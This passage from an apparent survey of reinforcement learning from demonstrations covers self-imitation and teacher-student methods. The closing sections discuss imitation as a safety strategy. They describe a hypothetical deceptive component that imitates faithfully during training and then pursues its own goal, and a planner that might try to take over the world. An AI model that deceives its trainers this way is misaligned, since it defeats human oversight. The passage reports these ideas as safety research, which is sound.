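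Resets address the same problem by letting the agent start with a partly built tower and experience the higher rewards. DeWeese and Qu's agent needed the same kind of help to learn what lay beyond the moat. Resets helped most with four blocks and the sparse reward, where success rose from 1% to 54%. They also helped with six blocks, but lowered success on the three easiest versions of the task. Nair and colleagues point out that resets over-represent the later stages of the task and make the critic's estimates unrealistically high. Resets also require a simulator or another way to restore an exact situation. They only start the agent where the demonstrator has been, so in the parking task, resets along the teacher's upper route would never have placed the car below the obstacle.

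The filter had a smaller effect. Without it, the agent took longer to learn to stack three blocks, and results on taller towers were mixed. The demonstrators had discarded more than half of their stacking demonstrations because they had knocked down the tower, so most of the remaining ones were worth copying. A puck-sliding task was a harder test of learning from poor examples, because only 7 of its 100 demonstrations succeeded. The full method still learned a much better policy than cloning.

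### When the value estimate is wrong

The filter depends on the critic's value estimates, which can be too high or too low. Suppose the agent has found an action worth 1 and the demonstrator's is worth 0.6. If the critic estimates the agent's action at 0.5, the filter pulls the agent back to the demonstrator's worse one. If the demonstrator's action is better but the critic rates the agent's higher, the filter switches off useful guidance. The critic is most likely to err on actions that neither the agent nor the demonstrator has tried often, which include most new strategies.

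Even an accurate critic can keep the agent at a local optimum, because it estimates the value of an action assuming the agent then follows its current policy. In the two-control machine, if the current policy sets the second control to A, the critic correctly gives a low value to setting the first to B, so the filter keeps favoring the demonstrator's A.

### Reducing the weight of demonstrations on a schedule

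Rajeswaran, Kumar and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Complex Dexterous Manipulation with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Demonstrations*, avoid this dependence by reducing the influence of demonstrations over time. Their method, DAPG, clones 25 demonstrations and then adds an imitation term to each policy-gradient update. At iteration k, its weight is

0.1 × 0.95ᵏ × (largest advantage in the agent's latest runs)

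where an action's advantage is how much better it is than the policy's average. The schedule halves the weight about every 14 iterations, for the same reason that others anneal an imitation penalty.

The imitation term continues after cloning because different parts of a demonstration become useful at different times. In a hammering task, the cloned policy could often pick up the hammer but seldom swung it near the nail. Once the agent had learned to hold the hammer properly, it could learn to swing from the same recordings.

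The tests used a simulated five-fingered hand with 24 joints. Without demonstrations, the agent needed a reward carefully designed to guide it through each task. DAPG, which used demonstrations, was rewarded only for completing the task.

| Task | Hours of robot experience with DAPG | Hours without demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Move an object | 5.8 | 98 |
| Hammer a nail | 6.1 | 50 |
| Open a door | 4.7 | 16.2 |
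| Turn a pen | 3.3 | 96 |

These times are for reaching 90% success, which took DAPG between 30 and 55 iterations. The scheduled factor had fallen to 21% of its starting value after 30 iterations and to 6% after 55.

DAPG kept the human style of movement even as the weight on the demonstrations fell. Rajeswaran and colleagues consider this an advantage, since the agents trained without demonstrations used odd grasps and did poorly when an object's size or mass changed. *Dexterous Manipulation with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), a follow-up on real robot hands, describes DAPG as outperforming the demonstrations while keeping their style. However, success rates on these tasks were near 100%, so a better technique could hardly have raised them, and we can't tell from them whether the hand missed one.

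### Inferring a reward from ranked demonstrations

T-REX, the method introduced in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, learns a reward function from demonstrations instead of copying the demonstrator's behavior. It requires several demonstrations of different quality, ranked from worst to best, but not the demonstrator's actions or the true reward.

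A neural network assigns a predicted reward r(s) to each situation s. T-REX takes short pieces from two demonstrations, i and j, and adds up the predicted rewards in each to get Rᵢ and Rⱼ. The predicted probability that j is better is

exp(Rⱼ) / [exp(Rᵢ) + exp(Rⱼ)]

If the totals are 1 and 3, for example, the network gives the second piece an 88% chance of being better. Training adjusts the rewards until these predictions match the ranking. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent then maximises the learned reward.

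This lets the agent aim beyond the best demonstration. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball to destroy a wall of bricks, and better demonstrations leave fewer bricks. A network that learns to reward missing bricks will give an even higher reward when more bricks are missing than in any demonstration.

The researchers took 12 demonstrations per game from partly trained agents. In one version they ranked the demonstrations by true score, and in another they asked online workers to compare videos. Accuracy here means the share of the workers' comparisons that agreed with the true scores.

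| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX with true ranking | Accuracy of workers' ranking | T-REX with workers' ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 63% | 3,457 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 88% | 253 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 59% | 0.03 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 78% | 2.5 |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | 80% | −13 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 76% | 66,082 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 80% | 655 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 85% | 1,005 |

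T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of eight games with the true ranking and in five with the workers' ranking. Errors in the workers' ranking made T-REX fail in Enduro, a racing game. But a ranking's accuracy alone doesn't predict the outcome, since T-REX did well in Beam Rider with a ranking almost as poor. In a separate test on the one-legged robot Hopper, T-REX tolerated errors in up to about 15% of the comparisons.

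T-REX's demonstrators were weak, which made them easier to beat. T-REX scored 221 in Breakout and 587 in Enduro, while DQfD, which had better demonstrations and the true reward, scored 308 and 1,930. When trained on recordings of novice humans, T-REX easily outscored the novices in Q*bert but scored zero in Montezuma's Revenge, where the best novice scored 2,600.

The high score in Q*bert is also poor evidence that T-REX learned what made the higher-ranked demonstrations better. Its learned reward matched the true score poorly on runs that were better than the demonstrations. The agent got its high score by repeatedly luring an enemy off the edge of the board, a trick that appeared in none of the demonstrations but that the game happened to reward.

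T-REX can beat a demonstrator and still keep the demonstrator's technique. When the simulated robot HalfCheetah learned from its weakest demonstrations, which showed it crawling, it crawled faster and covered a distance of 46.9, compared with 12.5 for the best of them. An agent trained on the true reward covered 199.1. Given better demonstrations, T-REX learned a nearly optimal gait and reached 143.4. Ranked crawling runs give evidence that faster crawling is better, but very little evidence about running.

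### Demonstrations combined with human preferences

In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) gathered comparisons during training instead of using a fixed ranking. Their agent started with DQfD's imitation stage but never received the game score. An annotator compared pairs of clips, each under two seconds long, and a network learned a reward from the choices. In most experiments the annotator was a program with access to the true score. The full schedule had 6,800 comparisons.

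The combination beat imitation alone in seven of nine games. Demonstrations made a large difference in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge, Private Eye and Q*bert. Without them, the agent made no progress in Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye.

Enduro shows that an agent can beat the demonstrator and still be influenced by the demonstrations. The human's best score was 803. The agent reached about 1,200 with demonstrations and about 1,600 without them. Additional comparisons raised its score only when it had no demonstrations. Ibarz and colleagues attribute this to the demonstrations working against the feedback.

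A weak demonstrator did no visible harm in Pong. The human lost by eight points on average, but the agent won by about 19 whether or not it trained on the recordings.

In Breakout, good players break through the wall so that the ball bounces around behind it, but the human demonstrator never did this. In some experiments, Ibarz and colleagues added automatic labels that always ranked a demonstration clip above a clip of the early agent. These labels helped in games that were hard to explore but lowered the score in Breakout. They build a preference for the demonstrator into the reward, so reducing the margin loss later would not remove that preference.

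Ibarz and colleagues also tried phasing out the margin loss. The score rose in Enduro, as expected if the loss had been keeping the agent on inferior actions. But it fell in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, because the agent still needed the demonstrations' guidance.

Human annotators sometimes created new ways for the agent to get stuck. They preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction, and the learned reward kept it repeating fruitless movements. In Montezuma's Revenge, the annotator penalised deaths, which the game score does not, and the agent became passive.

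### New strategies and refinements in recent robots

Recent robotics work often starts with a vision-language-action model, a neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. Developers train it to imitate demonstrations and may then improve it with reinforcement learning. In studies from 2025 and 2026, the reinforcement learning mostly made robots better at what they could already do, though there are a few reports of new behaviour.

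Refinement can help a lot because, as *Beyond Action Residuals* (2026) observes, a policy may already be capable of the right behaviour but select the wrong one or time it badly. *VLaRL* (2026) leaves the imitation-trained model unchanged and trains a small second network to correct its movements. Success on real robots rose in all eight combinations of task and model. With unfamiliar objects, it rose from 16 to 23 out of 40 trials at pushing blocks and from 22 to 25 at stacking cups. But in *VLA Adaptation with Real and Simulated Data* (2026), a similar network did not improve a chess-playing robot's performance in any of four runs.

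*VLA Model Post-Training via Action-Chunked PPO and Self Behavior Cloning* (2025) combines reinforcement learning with continued imitation. Starting from ten demonstrations, its robot reached an average success rate of 93%, compared with 70% from imitating the same ten and 89% from imitating a hundred. It also finished in fewer steps. The paper suggests that the robot may have found better strategies, but it could equally have performed the demonstrated strategy with less hesitation.

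*SimpleVLA-RL* reports a clearer case of new behaviour. During reinforcement learning, its policy found patterns that were absent from its earlier training, an effect the paper calls "pushcut". In *ADEPT* (Lee, Yin and colleagues, 2026), a robot hand also learned something its starting policy could not do. That policy could reach for a plate but not grasp it, because the plate was larger and flatter than the shapes it had practised on. Further training taught it to place the plate in a rack. However, the starting policy came from reinforcement learning on a general task, not from human demonstrations, so the result is only indirect evidence about imitation.

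Lee and colleagues had the same problem that ruined Nair's cloned actor. With ordinary fine-tuning, success at the original task fell to zero within a few updates. They prevented this mainly by lowering the actor's learning rate, which made each update smaller, so the hand changed its behaviour gradually and kept its old skills for longer. Training the critic first also made learning faster and more stable.

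New strategies are hardest to find when the starting policy never succeeds. Robots that start with such a policy usually explore by adding random noise to their movements. In *Venture*, Yardımcı (2026) argues that this noise varies existing skills but rarely produces a long new sequence of actions. Yardımcı cites an experiment by Kingetsu and colleagues in which the starting policy had zero success on 27 tasks. Reinforcement learning with noise raised success above zero on 10 of them and left the other 17 at zero. It also reduced success to zero on 3 tasks that the policy had partly solved. The 10 improved tasks show that reinforcement learning can sometimes work even when the measured starting success rate is zero.

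Yardımcı tried adding a reward for reaching unfamiliar situations. The test included 65 tasks that the starting policy had failed in all ten attempts. During training, the robot succeeded in 3 of 1,156 attempts at these tasks with the novelty reward and 5 of 1,106 without it. The result shows no sign of a benefit, but one training run of each kind is too few to rule one out.

*Prompt Driven Exploration* (2026) varies the robot's instructions rather than its movements. A second model reads summaries of earlier attempts and proposes new wordings, and the method keeps those that have led to at least one success. A new wording can make the robot try a whole behaviour it learned for another task, which small random movements would rarely produce. The method still can't find behaviours that the policy can't produce under any instruction.

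Reinforcement learning can also make a robot lose strategies it learned from demonstrations. *Unified Trajectory Matching Policy Optimization* (2026) cites recent evidence that such training can raise a robot's success rate while reducing its policy to a single behaviour. If an object then moves or the scene changes, that behaviour may fail, and the robot no longer has the alternatives its demonstrators showed it.

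## An agent that imitates its own best attempts

Human recordings can show an agent things it would never have tried. An agent can also use its own most successful runs as demonstrations, by storing them and training on them again. In this method, called self-imitation, the demonstrator is the learner on an earlier, luckier attempt. The stored runs contain only what the agent has already done, but they can still help because the agent may have done it only once.

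### Copying what turned out better than expected

Oh, Guo and colleagues (2018), in *Self-Imitation Learning*, added self-imitation to A2C, a standard reinforcement learning method with an actor and a critic. After each run, the agent stores every situation s and action a, along with R, the discounted return it collected from that point on. It then draws examples from this memory and adjusts its policy to minimise

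−log π(a|s) × max(R − V(s), 0)

where V(s) is the critic's current estimate of the return. If an action led to a return of 5 and the critic now expects 3, the update raises the action's probability with a weight of 2. If the critic expects 5 or more, the weight is zero and the example has no effect. A second term moves V(s) up towards R in the same cases, so a success loses its influence as the agent comes to expect it. The agent draws examples with a large gap more often, and makes four of these updates for every ordinary one.

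The rule is justified when the environment is deterministic, because a stored return of R then proves that the agent can earn at least R from that situation, so any lower estimate must be below the best achievable return. The argument fails when returns depend partly on chance. *Learning Self-Imitating Diverse Policies* (Gangwani, Liu and Peng, 2018) gives the example of two slot machines, one of which pays out slightly more often. Wins from both machines fill the memory, and the agent can't tell from the wins alone which machine is better.

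On 49 Atari games, self-imitation raised A2C's median score from 96% to 139% of a human expert's level. Scores improved in 35 of the games, though not always by much.

| Game | A2C | A2C with self-imitation |
|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 0 | 32 |
| Frostbite | 340 | 6,290 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 6 | 1,100 |
| Q*bert | 17,605 | 104,976 |
| Private Eye | 211 | 661 |
| James Bond | 399 | 311 |
| Demon Attack | 18,331 | 10,141 |

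In Montezuma's Revenge, A2C often picked up the first key but never learned to do so reliably. With self-imitation, it soon learned to, and could then discover that the key opens a door. With a setting chosen for games that are hard to explore, the self-imitating agent scored 2,500, while three agents that earned a bonus for visiting unfamiliar situations scored at most 273.

The survey *Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes self-imitation as passive exploration because it can only reinforce rewards the agent has already found. In Venture, Oh and colleagues' agent never found a reward and scored zero, while one of the agents with a novelty bonus reached 1,400. In Private Eye, even in its better setting, the self-imitating agent scored 8,684, about a fifth of DQfD's score with human recordings, though the two agents differ in other ways.

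Self-imitation can also make an agent settle too early. In James Bond and Star Gunner, Oh and colleagues found that the agent learned quickly at first but ended up with a suboptimal policy. Making fewer imitation updates, or giving them less weight later in training, solved the problem. The agent probably wasn't at a true local optimum, because reward could still improve its policy when it imitated less.

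### A nearby reward of 1 and a distant reward of 10

Suppose an agent starts each run at a junction. Turning left always earns 1. Turning right leads to six forks in a row, and at each fork one branch continues while the other ends the run with nothing. The reward after the last fork is 10. The agent knows nothing about the forks yet, so it chooses at random and gets through all six once in 64 tries on average. If it turns left with probability p, its chance of reaching the distant reward in any one run is (1 − p)/64.

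| Probability of turning left | Chance of the distant reward per run | Chance of reaching it at least once in 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 in 128 | Over 99.9% |
| 0.9 | 1 in 640 | 79% |
| 0.99 | 1 in 6,400 | 14% |
| 0.999 | 1 in 64,000 | 1.6% |

At p = 0.5, the average return is 0.58. A left turn returns 1, which is 0.42 above the average, so imitation makes left more likely. A failed run to the right returns 0, so the agent ignores it. At p = 0.9, a left turn is still 0.08 above the average. The push to the left weakens as p rises, but it reverses only if the agent reaches the 10.

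If the agent finds the distant reward before imitation has made turning left almost certain, the same rule helps it. The successful run's return exceeds the estimate by more than 9, so the agent replays the run often and can learn the whole route from a single success.

Ordinary reward learning also contributes to the trap. Until the agent has learned the forks, turning right is worth only 10/64, or about 0.16, on average, so reward learning favours turning left. Self-imitation speeds up this shift to the left, because the agent keeps learning from old left turns long after it made them.

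Oh and colleagues saw the same pattern in experiments in a small grid world, where an agent had to pick up a key, open a door and reach a treasure. With A2C alone, the agent tended to get no further than opening the door. With self-imitation added, it quickly learned to reach the treasure. The researchers then placed two apples, worth 1 each, near the start, and many agents learned to collect only the apples. The one version that consistently learned to collect everything combined self-imitation with a novelty bonus of β/√N for a situation visited N times. The bonus led the agent to reach the treasure more often, and imitation helped it repeat the success.

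Gangwani and colleagues built a maze with a nearby region that gives a reward of 1 per step and a region behind a wall that gives 10. Their agents used the same kind of discriminator bonus as POfD, but each agent's demonstrations were its own ten best runs. Eight agents trained independently this way got stuck in the nearby region. Eight agents trained with PPO and no imitation behaved similarly, which fits the calculation above.

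The bonus worked well when there was no such decoy. On the two-legged Walker robot, it raised the score from 252 to 2,996 when the whole reward was withheld until the end of each run. When the robot received its usual reward at every step, the score was slightly lower with self-imitation (3,263) than without it (3,401).

### Following old paths to new places

If an agent stores only its best runs, its memory can fill with slightly different versions of the same path to a nearby reward. *Self-Imitation Learning via Trajectory-Conditioned Policy for Hard-Exploration Tasks* (Guo, Choi and colleagues, 2019) therefore stores paths to as many different places as possible, including paths that have earned no reward so far.

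Each entry in the memory stores a place, the best path found to it, and the number of visits n. A place means the agent's location together with the positive reward it has collected, so standing at a door with a key and without one usually count as different places. The best path is the one with the highest reward or, if rewards are equal, the fewest steps. The agent checks every step of every run, so even a failed run can add many new paths.

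Before each run, the agent picks a stored path to follow:

1. In exploration mode, it picks a path with probability proportional to 1/√n. A path to a place it has visited four times is five times as likely as one to a place it has visited 100 times.
2. In imitation mode, it picks one of the highest-scoring paths.
3. The probability of imitation mode rises steadily from 0 to 1 over training.

The policy network receives the chosen path as an input, so one network can learn to follow many paths. The agent earns a small reward whenever it reaches one of the next few places on the path, plus any reward the task gives there. It may skip places, so its route can vary somewhat. At the end of the path it gets no further reward and acts randomly, which often takes it somewhere new.

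In the junction example, a run that passed two forks and then failed would stay in the memory even though it earned nothing. If the agent always followed its farthest path without mistakes and continued from there, it would fail once per fork on average and reach the reward of 10 after about seven runs. At p = 0.99, the self-imitating agent would need 6,400 runs.

Guo and colleagues tested the method on Apple-Gold, a grid world with two apples worth 1 each near the start and gold worth 10 farther away. Each step across the rocks on the way to the gold subtracts 0.05 from the return, and the agent has 45 steps. PPO, PPO with self-imitation, and PPO with a novelty bonus all settled on the two apples. The path-following agent reached the best possible return, 8.5.

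In Montezuma's Revenge, an agent that combined path-following with a novelty bonus scored 20,187, compared with 2,500 for Oh and colleagues' agent and 4,638 for DQfD with human recordings. An agent with the novelty bonus but no stored paths often used its keys on a nearby door and then could not open the level's last two doors. Early in training, the path-following agent scored lower than this one because it followed paths whether or not they led to reward. In Pitfall, where most actions lose points, the path-following agent scored 6,546.

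These Atari scores depend on the agent's exact location, which Guo and colleagues read from the game's internal memory and most agents don't have. An earlier agent with the same information and a novelty bonus scored 6,600 in Montezuma's Revenge, so the location alone doesn't explain the result. Stored paths are also less useful when the task changes between runs. When the gold appeared in random positions, the researchers had to train a second policy on the good paths they had collected.

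### Separating diversity from exploration

Path-following makes the agent remember its discoveries, follow them again and spend more time in rarely visited places. Guo and colleagues tested a variant that separates some of these effects. It had no exploration mode and always imitated the paths with the highest sum of reward and novelty bonus, the same quantity that PPO with the bonus is designed to maximise.

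On Apple-Gold, PPO and the imitating variant each found the gold in three of five training runs. The variant learned to collect it reliably in all three, while PPO went back to the apples. Memory therefore helped the agent keep collecting gold it had already found, without making it more likely to find the gold in the first place. The full method did better than the variant, probably because it deliberately chose paths to rarely visited places. It chose these paths by visit count, so diversity in this method is itself a form of exploration.

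These results also don't prove that a diverse memory was necessary. On Apple-Gold, Guo and colleagues compared their method with self-imitation alone and with the novelty bonus alone, but not with the two combined. That combination had solved Oh and colleagues' apple task with an ordinary memory.

Gangwani and colleagues come closer to isolating the effect of diversity. They trained eight self-imitating agents together, with a gradually weakened term that encouraged them to behave differently from one another. In the maze, several of these agents reached the region with a reward of 10. The eight independent agents had failed to reach it, so having eight agents was not enough on its own.

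The researchers also compared groups of eight agents on robot tasks with sparse rewards, giving every group the same amount of simulated experience. Pushing the agents' behaviour apart worked better than pushing their network parameters apart. Two networks with very different parameters can still act alike. When nothing pushed the agents apart, the memories for the one-legged Hopper contained only runs in which it stood still and collected a small reward for not falling over.

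Even so, differences between agents may not be enough if each one explores poorly. When Guo and colleagues reproduced this method on Apple-Gold with eight agents, the group covered more of the map than ordinary self-imitation did, but no agent found the best path.

Newer work mostly tests how much to imitate. In *Match or Replay*, Chaudhary, Behera and Mondal (2026) store the agent's ten best runs and, in tasks with sparse rewards, train on one of them instead of a new run about 30% of the time. In simulated mazes, this beat Oh and colleagues' method and Gangwani and colleagues' method. In 3D navigation tasks, PPO sometimes succeeded but then lost the successful behaviour as it trained on new data, and replay prevented this. Across the mazes and a set of robot tasks, an imitation setting between 0.1 and 0.3 generally worked best, and heavier imitation led to worse policies. However, each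 3D task had only one source of reward, so none tested whether moderate replay avoids a decoy.

In *Learn the Ropes, Then Trust the Wins*, Qin, Tan and colleagues (2025) found that replaying a few early successes stopped a language-model agent from exploring. They then measured the separate effects of self-imitation and extra exploration. On simulated household tasks, delayed self-imitation raised a small model's success rate from 73% to 77%, and adding a temporary reward for interacting more raised it to 89%. A larger model succeeded on 91% of tasks with self-imitation alone, but only 85% with both.

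### Curiosity alongside a demonstration

A novelty bonus can also accompany someone else's demonstration. Chen and Xu (2020), in *Policy Gradient from Demonstration and Curiosity*, give the agent the reward

r + λ₁ log D + λ₂ C

where r is the task's own reward and D is a discriminator's estimate of the probability that the agent's behaviour came from the expert. C is a curiosity reward between 0 and 1. It grows with the error of a second network that tries to predict the result of each action, so it fades as the agent's surroundings become familiar. The idea is that the agent imitates where it has a demonstration to follow and explores where it has neither a demonstration nor a reward.

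Chen and Xu used a single demonstration in each of three grid worlds: an empty room, a room where the agent needs a key to open a door, and a maze of four rooms. The agent received a task reward only at the goal, which was at most 1 and shrank with every step taken. Their agent averaged 0.82 in the empty room and 0.96 in each of the other two worlds. In the four-room maze, PPO without a demonstration or curiosity averaged 0.29.

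They also trained the agent without the demonstration, and it learned more slowly in all three worlds. They did not train it with the demonstration but without curiosity, so the experiment can't show what curiosity added. None of the worlds contained a smaller reward near the start.

With the weights they chose, curiosity would also do little to counter a poor demonstration, because λ₁ was ten times λ₂ in every world. A step that the discriminator gives a 1% chance of being the expert's earns 3.9λ₁ less than one it gives a 50% chance. That difference is 39 times the largest curiosity reward for a step. If the single demonstration led to a reward of 1, the agent would lose far more by leaving the demonstrated path than curiosity could make up for, at least until it found something better.

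## A demonstrator who deliberately acts like the learner

In most of the methods so far, the demonstrator acts normally and only the learner adjusts. In the mid-2010s, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed that a human demonstrator should adjust too, by doing the task in a way the learner can copy. He set out the idea in a series of blog posts on the website Arbital, including *Mimicry and meeting halfway*.

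Another post in the series, *Against mimicry*, explains why ordinary copying isn't enough. A human stacks blocks in three seconds and succeeds in 95% of attempts, while in the other 5% the pile collapses. A robot needs ten seconds to stack the blocks, but it can fail in much the same way as the human. Since the human never stacks slowly, the robot imitates the human most closely by failing every time.

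The KL divergence gives the same result. It is about 3.0 for a robot that always fails and infinite for a robot that ever stacks slowly. With a KL penalty towards this human, failing would be the best policy, no matter how large the reward for stacking. If the human slowed down and took ten seconds, the robot could copy a successful demonstration.

### How the game works

Christiano describes the proposal as a game with three players. Hugh is the human demonstrator, Arthur is the AI system that learns, and Eva is a second AI system that judges their attempts. In each round:

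1. Hugh performs the task successfully, in a way that makes his attempt look as much like Arthur's as possible.
2. Arthur makes its own attempt, which it tries to make look like Hugh's.
3. Eva guesses which attempt came from whom. It scores 1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong, and Arthur gets the opposite score.

Arthur gets no reward for succeeding at the task. It learns to succeed because Hugh always does, so Eva can identify Arthur by recognising its failures. Eva serves the same purpose as the discriminator in POfD, but POfD's demonstrations are fixed and its learner also receives the task's reward.

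The game stops when a player can't improve. If it stops because Eva can no longer tell Hugh and Arthur apart, Arthur has learned the task. It can also stop because Hugh can't succeed while looking like Arthur, or because Arthur can't look like Hugh.

Christiano says the scheme can teach Arthur whatever is in the "intersection" of Hugh's and Arthur's abilities. Suppose Eva can learn to divide the ways of doing a task into those it attributes to Hugh and those it attributes to Arthur. If Hugh can't learn any of the methods attributed to Arthur, and Arthur can't learn any of those attributed to Hugh, the task is outside the intersection. If Eva can't learn such a division, the task is inside it.

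The intersection of H and A can be much weaker than either player. If Hugh can only walk and Arthur can only crawl, each can cross a room, but the intersection contains no way of moving, because walking is only in H and crawling is only in A.

The intersection also depends on what Eva can see. If Eva could see only that each player had reached the far side of the room, walking and crawling would look the same to it, and Arthur could pass the test by crawling. But Eva would then also miss any damage Arthur did on the way.

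### Giving up the stars

*Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* applies the idea to a video game in which the human sometimes collects a star, which the AI can't learn to do. Eva may then learn the rule that any player who collects a star is human. If Arthur spends its training trying to get stars, it may score very few points, even if it could have matched the human's score in other ways. Christiano's solution is for the human to find out what Eva has learned, stop collecting stars and look for the highest score available without them. Eva then trains on the new play, and the process repeats if it finds another difference.

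This makes imitation possible, but it could leave both players with a poor method. Suppose a good run scores 600 points without stars and 1,000 with them, and Arthur later becomes able to collect stars.

| Hugh collects stars | Arthur collects stars | Eva can tell them apart | Arthur's points |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | 600 |
| Yes | No | Yes | 600 |
| No | Yes | Yes | 1,000 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 1,000 |

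Once both players have stopped collecting stars, neither has a reason within the game to start again. Whichever player collects one stops looking like the other, and Arthur would also lose to Eva despite earning more points. In the two-control machine, too, both settings have to change together before anything improves.

This trap is an inference from the rules of the game. None of Christiano's posts on mimicry mentioned here discusses local optima. In those posts, the game succeeds once Eva can't tell the players apart, provided that Arthur performs the task to the required standard.

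Hugh can escape the trap if he knows that stars are valuable. He can occasionally collect one to see whether Arthur can now follow, or he can raise the standard. For example, if the task is to score at least 900 points, Hugh has to collect stars, and Arthur has to learn to collect them or be identified. But if neither player knows the better method, nothing in the game leads them to look for it.

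Arthur may also get stuck before it matches Hugh. Christiano modelled the game on apprenticeship learning, a 2004 method by Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng in which a learner trains until a classifier can't distinguish it from an expert. *Model-Free Imitation Learning with Policy Optimization* (2016) extended that approach to neural networks, but its method is guaranteed to converge only to a local minimum of the difference between learner and expert.

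Rewarding Arthur with the game's points could end the deadlock if it tried a star and the extra points outweighed the penalty for being identified. But *Elaborations on apprenticeship learning* recommends research that avoids rewards from the environment, even where good ones exist, because Christiano suspected that methods based on them would be hard to scale up safely. *Against mimicry*, however, calls maximisation a sensible fallback when exact imitation is impossible. The system could infer the human's goal and pursue it, or maximise a rater's score for how well its actions reproduce the intended behaviour.

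### Teachers that adapt to their students

A teacher can start with easy methods and move towards better ones as the learner improves. He, Daumé and Eisner (2012), in *Imitation Learning by Coaching*, add a coach for learners that can't copy an expert directly. In each situation the coach demonstrates the action with the highest value of

λ × (learner's current score for the action) − (loss on the task)

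Suppose the learner's score is 2 for an easy action with a loss of 0.4, and 0 for the best action, which has no loss. The coach shows the easy action while λ is above 0.2 and the best action once λ falls below it. Lowering λ below 0.2 during training therefore keeps the coach from staying with the easy action. This requires an expert who already knows the best action, as Hugh does with the stars.

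In robotics, the teacher is often a policy trained by reinforcement learning with information that the student won't have. *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (2020) found that students did better when the teacher's information advantage was smaller. In *Student-Informed Teacher Training*, Messikommer, Xing and colleagues (2024) apply the imitation penalty to the teacher, which loses reward for acting differently from the student. In one test, the teacher can tell the safe path through a maze from lava, but the two look the same to the student. A teacher trained without the penalty takes the path through the maze, and its student can't follow. With the penalty, the teacher goes around the maze, and the student reaches the goal in every test run.

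In another test, a drone had to avoid pillars. The teacher knew where the pillars were, while the student had only a camera with a limited view. The teachers succeeded more than 98% of the time, but a student cloned from an ordinary teacher succeeded only 5% of the time. With the penalty, the teacher learned to point the camera in the direction of flight, and the student succeeded 46% of the time. Most of this gain came from training the teacher and student together with a shared output network. With that change, the student succeeded 38% of the time even when the teacher did not adapt to the student.

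The penalty can also make the teacher worse. In *Teacher-Student Representational Alignment for Reinforcement Learning-Driven Imitation Learning*, Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork (2026) compared the penalty with their own method, which trains the teacher on a representation that keeps only what both teacher and student can observe. In the first task below, the agent crosses a grid with obstacles, and in the second it collects boxes in a room.

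| Training of the teacher | Grid: teacher | Grid: student | Boxes: teacher | Boxes: student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 100% | 19% | 100% | 47% |
| With a penalty for differing from the student | 91% | 72% | 94% | 51% |
| With private information hidden | 100% | 100% | 99% | 98% |

Hiding the information almost closed the gap between teacher and student. It lowered the teacher's success rate by only one percentage point on the boxes task and not at all on the grid, but success rates don't measure speed. The fastest teacher on the grid never turns, because it can see in every direction. A teacher that the student can copy has to keep turning to look where it is going, and it would still do so if the student later got better sensors.

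A teacher can sometimes adapt to the student without using a worse method. In *Learning from an Imitable Teacher*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot arm to insert letter-shaped pegs into slots with 4 mm of clearance. Their scripted teacher almost always succeeded, but it paused for 10 to 15 steps with the peg in place before letting go. The student couldn't tell how long it had been waiting, so it learned to keep waiting. One version failed all 240 attempts, typically by holding the peg until time ran out.

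The revised teacher paused for less time, demonstrated recoveries from misaligned grasps and corrected the student's own mistakes. The competition score for the task rose from 0.44 to 0.82 with the same network and 32% more data, and later reached 0.88. The separate effects are unclear because several changes were made at once, but the teacher lost nothing of value by shortening its pauses.

### Accepting a lower ceiling for safety

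Christiano was willing to give up some performance for safety. *Elaborations on apprenticeship learning* distinguishes liberal copying, in which the learner infers the expert's goals and may pursue them by very different means, from conservative copying, in which it stays close to the expert's behaviour. Christiano preferred conservative copying because he didn't trust a system's inferences about human goals as a basis for judging behaviour wildly different from the expert's.

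In the three-player game, only Hugh chooses actions for their effects on the world. Arthur tries to look like Hugh, so he is unlikely to devise a harmful plan that Hugh would never carry out. If Eva can recognise a catastrophe, she would identify Arthur as soon as he caused one, and the system can block any action she attributes to him. But Christiano also warns that an imperfect imitator may do things the human wouldn't, as the block-stacking robot shows.

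In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter apply the safety argument to much more powerful systems, where the concern is human extinction rather than the collisions that the parking controller risked by exploring away from its teacher. They reason that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few would allow extinction if they had it. An AI system that took control and let humanity die out would therefore be an extremely poor imitation of a human. They conclude that an advanced imitator is unlikely to do this, since it should imitate well. They contrast such imitators with reinforcement learning agents that plan over the long term, which are trained to be as competent as possible rather than as human-like as possible.

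The argument depends on the imitation remaining good after training. One objection, adapted from work by Evan Hubinger and colleagues on deceptive alignment, is that a network might contain a component with its own goal. The component would predict human actions accurately during training so that training left it unchanged, then pursue its goal once people used the system. The network's training results would look just like an ordinary imitator's.

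Cohen and Hutter give two replies. First, the component would need to believe that its outputs affect a world that continues after the next training update, and it doesn't need that belief to predict well. Second, some other part of the network would have to do the imitation. The component would only approve that part's output, so training should gradually replace the component with something simpler. They admit that the second reply is "not a knockdown argument", because it depends partly on how the network is built. Both replies make the scenario less likely, but accurate imitation in training can't rule it out.

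David Krueger raised a different objection, that planning as effectively as possible may be simpler to learn than planning as a human does. In the online discussion *Just Imitate Humans?*, Cohen answered that the data would quickly rule out such a planner, since it would try to take over the world and the humans in the data don't. Krueger called this "a very good argument" but pointed out that neural networks may learn a general skill first and its exceptions later. A network could then be dangerous partway through training, when it plans well but hasn't yet learned human limits.

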